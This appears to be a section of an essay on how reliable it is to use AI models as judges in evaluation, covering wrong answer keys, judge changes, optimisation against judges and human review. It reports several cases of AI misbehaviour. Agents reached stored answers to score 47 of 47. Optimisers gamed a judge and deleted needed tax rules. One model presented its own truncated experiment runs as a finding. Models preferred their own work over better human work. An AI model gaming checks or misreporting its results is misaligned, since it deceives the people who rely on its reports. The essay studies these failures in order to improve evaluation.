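Even world experts make mistakes of this kind when the problems are hard enough. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which an expert in the exact area could solve in about a day. One asks for the width of the main disturbances in a fluid flowing over a plate, another for the rate at which hypothetical particles turn into light. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions. The researchers converted the answers to hard-to-guess numbers and compared each AI agent's result with the expert's, without using a model as judge.

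OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. It initially seemed to have made several more errors, but the researchers reviewed these with the experts and found subtle mistakes in the original human solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. Two other problems did not specify all their conventions, so the researchers accepted more than one answer, which shows that rating indeterminacy can occur even in calculations.

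Suppose two judges each grade 100 answers, and their grades are compared with expert labels, five of which are wrong. Judge A grades every answer correctly, so it agrees with the experts on 95. Judge B makes the same five mistakes as the experts, perhaps because it learned from the same flawed paper, and four more of its own, so it agrees with them on 96.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert labels | 95% | 96% |
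| True accuracy | 100% | 91% |

When human labels contain systematic mistakes, measuring agreement with them favours the judge that makes the same mistakes, as it would with any faulty reference rater. Random errors in the labels would lower both judges' scores but keep them in the right order. A larger sample would not remove the bias, because it would contain more of the same mistakes.

The problem grows as the graded models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5% of problems and a correct answer never matches a wrong key. If a model is right on 60% of the problems, the key marks 43% of its answers wrong, and about 7% of those are really correct. If a model is right on 98%, the key marks only 6.9% wrong, but 71% of those are really correct. (This assumes that the model is as accurate on problems with a wrong key as on the rest, and that its wrong answers never match one.)

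In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed, in their own subfields, 308 apparent model errors from six physics benchmarks. In 194 cases the question was flawed or the reference solution was wrong, in 95 the grading method had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 (6%) were real mistakes by the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal.

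For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Questions that a strong model repeatedly fails are more likely to be faulty, so the share of faults in this sample is much higher than in a benchmark as a whole. The overall rate can still be high. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-written questions, the reviewers found faults in 86 of 202 questions, or 43%. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on all 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 in which they found no faults.

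### How experts can repair the labels

Defenders of human labels can point out that human experts found and corrected all these mistakes by working out the solutions again. In the example with two judges, experts could re-examine every answer on which either judge disagreed with the labels. They would find the five wrong labels among judge A's disagreements and confirm the four labels that judge B disagreed with. Against the corrected labels, judge A would score 100% and judge B 91%. A judge that disagrees with people for good reasons is therefore useful for improving the labels, as long as someone reviews the disagreements before calculating the score.

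Reviewing only disagreements misses any mistake that the model and the expert share, as does the workflow at Meta. In TheoPhysEval, a shared mistake is unlikely to arise by chance because the answers are hard to guess. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not be sure that the solutions were fully independent. Reviewing a random sample of agreements as well would show how common shared mistakes are. For two of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered. In one of these, a 50-question test of condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 questions and removed one.

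Correcting labels this way requires qualified people. On the other benchmark, the reviewers covered 56 of 70 problems because they lacked experts for the rest. Known-answer tests also depend on qualified people when the answers have to be worked out by hand. A panel also has to solve the problem independently before reading the model's solution, or a persuasive argument could lead it to change a correct label.

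### When the raters' verdict is the target

Some questions have no correct answer beyond what people prefer. If a travel company wants to know which of two itineraries its customers prefer, a customer who picks the beach over the museum tour is not making a mistake, so agreement with customers remains the right test of a judge. The raters need to resemble the company's customers, and the labels need to record how opinion divides. If 55% prefer the beach and 45% the tour, a majority label records only "beach", and the company would not see that it could sell both.

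Preferences can still depend on false beliefs. A customer may choose the museum tour because its itinerary confidently lists a visit on Monday, when the museum is closed. That choice shows what the customer wanted when reading the itinerary, but it poorly predicts how satisfied they will be on Monday. The company could have customers compare the itineraries for appeal and have an employee check the opening hours. It would then need to measure its judge's agreement with the customers on appeal separately from its agreement with the checked facts on accuracy.

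## Whether evaluation by models alone stays reliable in use

After validation, people usually use a judge's verdicts directly to rank systems on a leaderboard, choose training examples for the next model, or approve a new version of a chatbot for release, often with nobody reading the verdicts. But the agreement score applies to one judge, one prompt, one set of outputs and one set of labels. The judge, prompt or outputs can change later, and developers can tune the graded system to the judge. The labels may also have been wrong from the start, and using the judge more will not reveal that.

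### When the outputs change

A judge has to score new kinds of output whenever a developer updates a model or customers start asking about something new. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* lists 14 recurring faults in model-based evaluation. In one, called "old systems", researchers show that a judge can identify the best past systems, then rely on it to do the same for future ones. They get no warning if this fails, because the judge returns a score for every output whether or not it can still tell good from bad.

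Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running judges in industry on contract review and code quality. One judge scored directories of code from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 directories until it gave the same score as senior engineers on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54, it matched the reference score on 28 (51.9%). If it still matched on the original 12, it matched on only 16 of the 39 new directories (41%).

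Besides new code, this drop could also have come from a prompt fitted to quirks of the 15 directories, or from the other 39 scores, which a model imitating the engineers had supplied. Singh and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, since their judges lost accuracy on stronger models' answers even though the labels were mathematically determined. To detect such a loss, a team needs new labels for the system's current outputs, because repeating the original validation only retests the old ones.

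### When the judge changes

The first chatbot in the earlier pass-rate example gave good replies 64% of the time, but its judge, with a specificity of 0.6, passed 72% of all its replies. If the company switches to a better judge, with a specificity of 0.7 and the same sensitivity, the reported rate falls to 68.4%. A manager could easily conclude that the chatbot has got worse, although only the judge has changed.

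*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studied the effect of replacing a judge model with a larger or newer version. Four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax judged the same three sets of response pairs, which gave 18 comparisons between adjacent sizes or releases. Only two showed a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. The largest Qwen3 was much more accurate than the smallest on pairs written to mislead judges (67.8% against 46.3%), but no better on general questions (76.9% against 77.9%). The newest MiniMax still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on the misleading pairs when the two responses swapped places.

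The 16 other steps do not show that replacing a judge is harmless. Two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes, so a system could rank first under one judge and third under the other.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. With identical grading criteria, Wahi's code judge matched the reference scores on 23 of the 54 directories when it gave its score before its reasons, and on 28 when it gave its reasons first. The second result was only three directories better than the original prompt's, but four rounds of rewriting the criteria had produced no improvement.

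The software that processes a judge's answers can also affect its measured accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points after the first round. But their program had recorded any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for response A and hadn't kept the original text, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from debate and how much from the program recovering those answers. They recommend storing the raw outputs and reporting how the program treats unreadable ones.

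As a simple precaution, a team can have the old and new judges score the same stored outputs before it switches. Any difference in scores must then come from the judges. If the old judge is proprietary, the team has to do this before the provider retires it.

### When developers optimise for the judge

Developers often produce many versions of a system, score each with a judge and keep the one that scores highest, and an automatic optimiser does the same thing faster.

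When a judge model's scores are used to pick the best of several prompts, the winner's score tends to be too high, even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all give good answers 70% of the time, and each is tested on its own 100 questions. By chance, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner will appear to succeed about 78.6% of the time. Testing the winner on new questions removes this upward bias.

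If the judge makes a mistake consistently, testing on new questions does not help, because versions that benefit from the mistake keep winning. In one of Wahi's contract-review tests, the judge had to decide whether an agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% during optimisation because the agent's explanations suited the judge better, although the agent was no better at identifying problems.

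In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied optimisation on a much larger scale. Their system writes English-language test questions for American schools, and a commercial evaluator scores them. Each verdict feeds into later prompts, either as an example or as one of 44,844 rules taken from the evaluator's comments. In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed.

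The researchers then tested how reliable that figure was by having three judges from other vendors rescore 390 questions without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The judges agreed with the evaluator on which questions to accept with a kappa of only about 0.13, and they agreed with one another no better. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes, so this doesn't show that the questions are bad, but it does mean that another judge could have reported a quite different pass rate. The comparison between formats was more reliable, since all three judges also found the fill-in-the-blank questions weaker than the multiple-choice ones. The study had no student answers, which would be better evidence than any judge's opinion.

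### The inverted label

In another of Wahi's cases, human reviewers correctly marked whether contract clauses broke the rules and wrote comments explaining why. The program that turned their feedback into labels searched each record for a particular piece of text and, if the text was missing, labelled the clause as compliant, even when the comment described a violation. As a result, an agreement without its mandatory tax clauses entered the test set as compliant.

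1. The agent under test correctly reported that the tax clauses were missing.
2. The judge compared this answer with the label and scored it as a false alarm.
3. The optimiser treated the false alarm as a fault to fix.
4. It deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score and made it worse at its job.

The bad label changed what the agent did with every later contract, whereas in a one-off evaluation it would have taken one point off the agent's score. The small test sets made this more likely. Several of Wahi's sets had 17 cases, so one wrong label could move the pass rate by 5.9 percentage points. If the test set had included two correctly labelled contracts with the same omission, they would have outweighed the wrong one, and deleting the rules would have lowered the score.

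Wahi now applies five layers of checks to the optimiser. Agents run where they cannot reach stored answers, and the models that propose or review changes cannot apply them. Fixed rules reject certain edits even if a reviewing model has approved them. The optimiser never sees some of the test cases, and a few cases can be passed only by cheating. However, Wahi does not credit any of these checks with catching the inverted label when describing it, and none of the 13 interventions logged over about 50 rounds of optimisation concerned a wrong label.

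These checks would probably miss the error. Running the test again would only confirm the higher score, the hidden cases got their labels from the same faulty program, and deleting a rule can be a small, permitted edit. Comparing the label with the reviewer's comment would reveal the error. A person could do this for a random sample of cases, or a model could flag every comment that seems to contradict its label.

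Wahi is clearer about what caught several other failures:

| Failure | What caught it |
|---|---|
| An optimiser broke a judge's prompt, and a default score made the result look like an improvement | A human audit |
| Agents scored 47 out of 47 because they could reach stored answers; without access, the score was 32 | A faulty test case that no honest agent could pass |
| Six edits made the agents worse, one of them cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3% | Running the tests again |
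| Five edits broke fixed limits | Automatic rules |

A reviewing model had approved all six harmful edits in the third row. Wahi's log also lists the broken prompt among the automatic interventions, although according to the text the automatic check promoted it and only a human audit caught it. The total of 13 may therefore slightly overstate what the automatic checks caught.

### Judges inside the systems they grade

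A judge can also be part of the system it grades. A search engine might use a model to rate 100 documents and show the highest-rated ones first. If a leaderboard then uses the same model to score search engines, this engine has already picked its results using the ratings of the model that scores it.

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz argued that building judges into systems undermines the judges' earlier validation. Researchers measure a judge's agreement with people on a set of systems, most of which contain no such judge. High agreement encourages developers to build judges into their systems, and human raters confirm that the systems improve. But the leaderboard then covers a different population of systems, for which nobody has measured the judge's agreement with people. Inferior systems can then appear to be improvements, and companies may adopt them.

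A short calculation shows how a real improvement can still produce a wrong ranking. As in the formula for range restriction, s is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the judge's error. If both follow a normal distribution and a system uses the judge to choose among its drafts, then on average:

real gain = measured gain × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the standard deviations of the drafts' true quality (s) and of the judge's error (e) are both half a point on a five-point scale, so that half of the measured gain is real. System A writes four drafts and submits the one the judge scores highest. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so A's measured gain is 0.73 points and its real gain is 0.36. System B doesn't use the judge but writes better drafts, and its measured and real gains are both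 0.50, so the judge ranks it below A even though its real gain is larger.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, also with Dietz as first author, demonstrates the effect with 60 search systems from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign. The judge, Umbrela, uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is to a query. The researchers compared the systems' rankings under Umbrela's labels with their rankings under human labels, then repeated the comparison after Umbrela had reordered every system's results.

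| | Original systems | After reordering by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between the two rankings | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in opposite order | 8% | 18% |

Reordering also improved the results according to the human labels, so developers have good reason to do it. Among the top 20 systems, however, tau fell to 0.44, which means that roughly 28% of pairs of systems were ranked in the opposite order under Umbrela's labels and the human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels.

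This is an extreme case, because the researchers reordered the documents with the same labels they later used for scoring. A system built around a different judge would probably gain a smaller unfair advantage. Reordering may also have made the systems more alike and therefore harder to rank, but that wouldn't explain the near-perfect scores.

Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge's scores. The judge must be independent of the systems it grades. It should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, not give one overall impression. The evaluation needs human material that a model could not guess, such as a list of facts a good answer must contain. And people must supply new judgments in every round.

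The last condition is the most expensive, but it's hard to avoid. According to Dietz, developers can copy other safeguards, such as panels of judges or varied prompts, into their systems. They can also train systems on existing human labels, but not on judgments people haven't made yet.

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. People grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the grading criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every such piece of work if it had come from a person.

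In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In an automated evaluation that nobody checked, that finding could have been published.

The next round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October, their predecessors had tied at 65% on the hand-graded tasks.

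The index and the hand grades measure different things, so both could be accurate. The tasks are few and come from one organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold for other tasks. But anyone who relied on the index to choose a model for work like Epoch's would have missed a large difference.

Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. If Epoch had let a model choose between its own draft and a human colleague's, Epoch could have published the worse one. This wouldn't necessarily happen every time, because self-preference varies between models, but a team that read only the winning draft couldn't tell whether the other was better.

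### The limits of human review

People also sometimes prefer AI work to human work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases without knowing which were which, which suggests that the result was not just an AI judge favouring AI writing.

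King and Worthington also note that human review is slow and expensive, and that reviewers often disagree and miss major errors. The evidence they cite on AI reviews is mixed. In a study of 119 articles, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but in another study of 40 manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Human review can also become a formality, which *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* calls the "rubber-stamp effect". People who see a model's answer before giving their own are more likely to agree with it, even when it is plainly wrong, and fatigue makes this worse. A company might then record that a person approved every verdict, although that person changed almost nothing. The paper recommends mixing in deliberately wrong labels and rewarding reviewers who notice them. Having people label first, as Meta does, avoids the problem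 for the first reviewer.

Privacy limits human review too. The same paper describes Valence, a company whose AI coaches people through difficulties at work. Valence uses a judge partly so that human reviewers do not have to read sensitive conversations.

For some tasks, an automatic check is better than either a person or a model. Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, however convincing its comments are. The design company Canva generates artificial documents and queries to test its search engine, so it knows which document each query should find. These checks cover only what their designers thought of, and the tests can be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to decide on the other four.

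### Which verdicts can go unreviewed

A verdict needs less review if a later step will catch its errors, and more if another system will learn from them.

| Use of the verdicts | Can they go unreviewed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which outputs people read first | Yes | People still make the decision |
| Discarding clearly weak versions before a trial with users | Yes | The trial tests the versions that remain |
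| Selecting training examples | Only with regular spot checks | The next model learns the judge's consistent errors |
| Ranking closely matched systems | No | A small bias can reverse the order |
| Guiding repeated optimisation | No | Each round can build on the same error |
| Approving a release that could cause serious harm | No | One rare failure may matter more than the average |

Canva's search tests fall in the second row. Canva uses them to reject bad changes early, then tests the rest on real users. A mistaken approval therefore does little harm, but a mistaken rejection is harder to notice because the change never reaches a user. Including a few rejected changes in the user trial would show how often the early tests reject good ones.

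It is still practical for people to review every output when there are few of them and the conclusion matters. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports how often AI agents complete freelance projects as well as a paid professional. People compare each piece of work with the professional's version. The best agent succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test was first released. A judge that accepted every success but also one in ten failures would have put the current figure at about 24%.

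When a model judge is used for optimisation, reviewing a sample of its verdicts in each round is usually enough to notice a growing gap between the judge and people. Statistical correction can use the same sample to adjust the average. The reviewers should also check some of the labels.

Release decisions are harder because the failures that matter may be rare. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of finding no failure in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A reviewer who reads 300 replies and finds no dangerous one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replies, all reviewed without a mistake. Few companies will pay for that, so people also need to test the situations most likely to cause harm, and developers should block the worst actions with fixed rules, such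 as requiring a person to approve any refund above a set amount.
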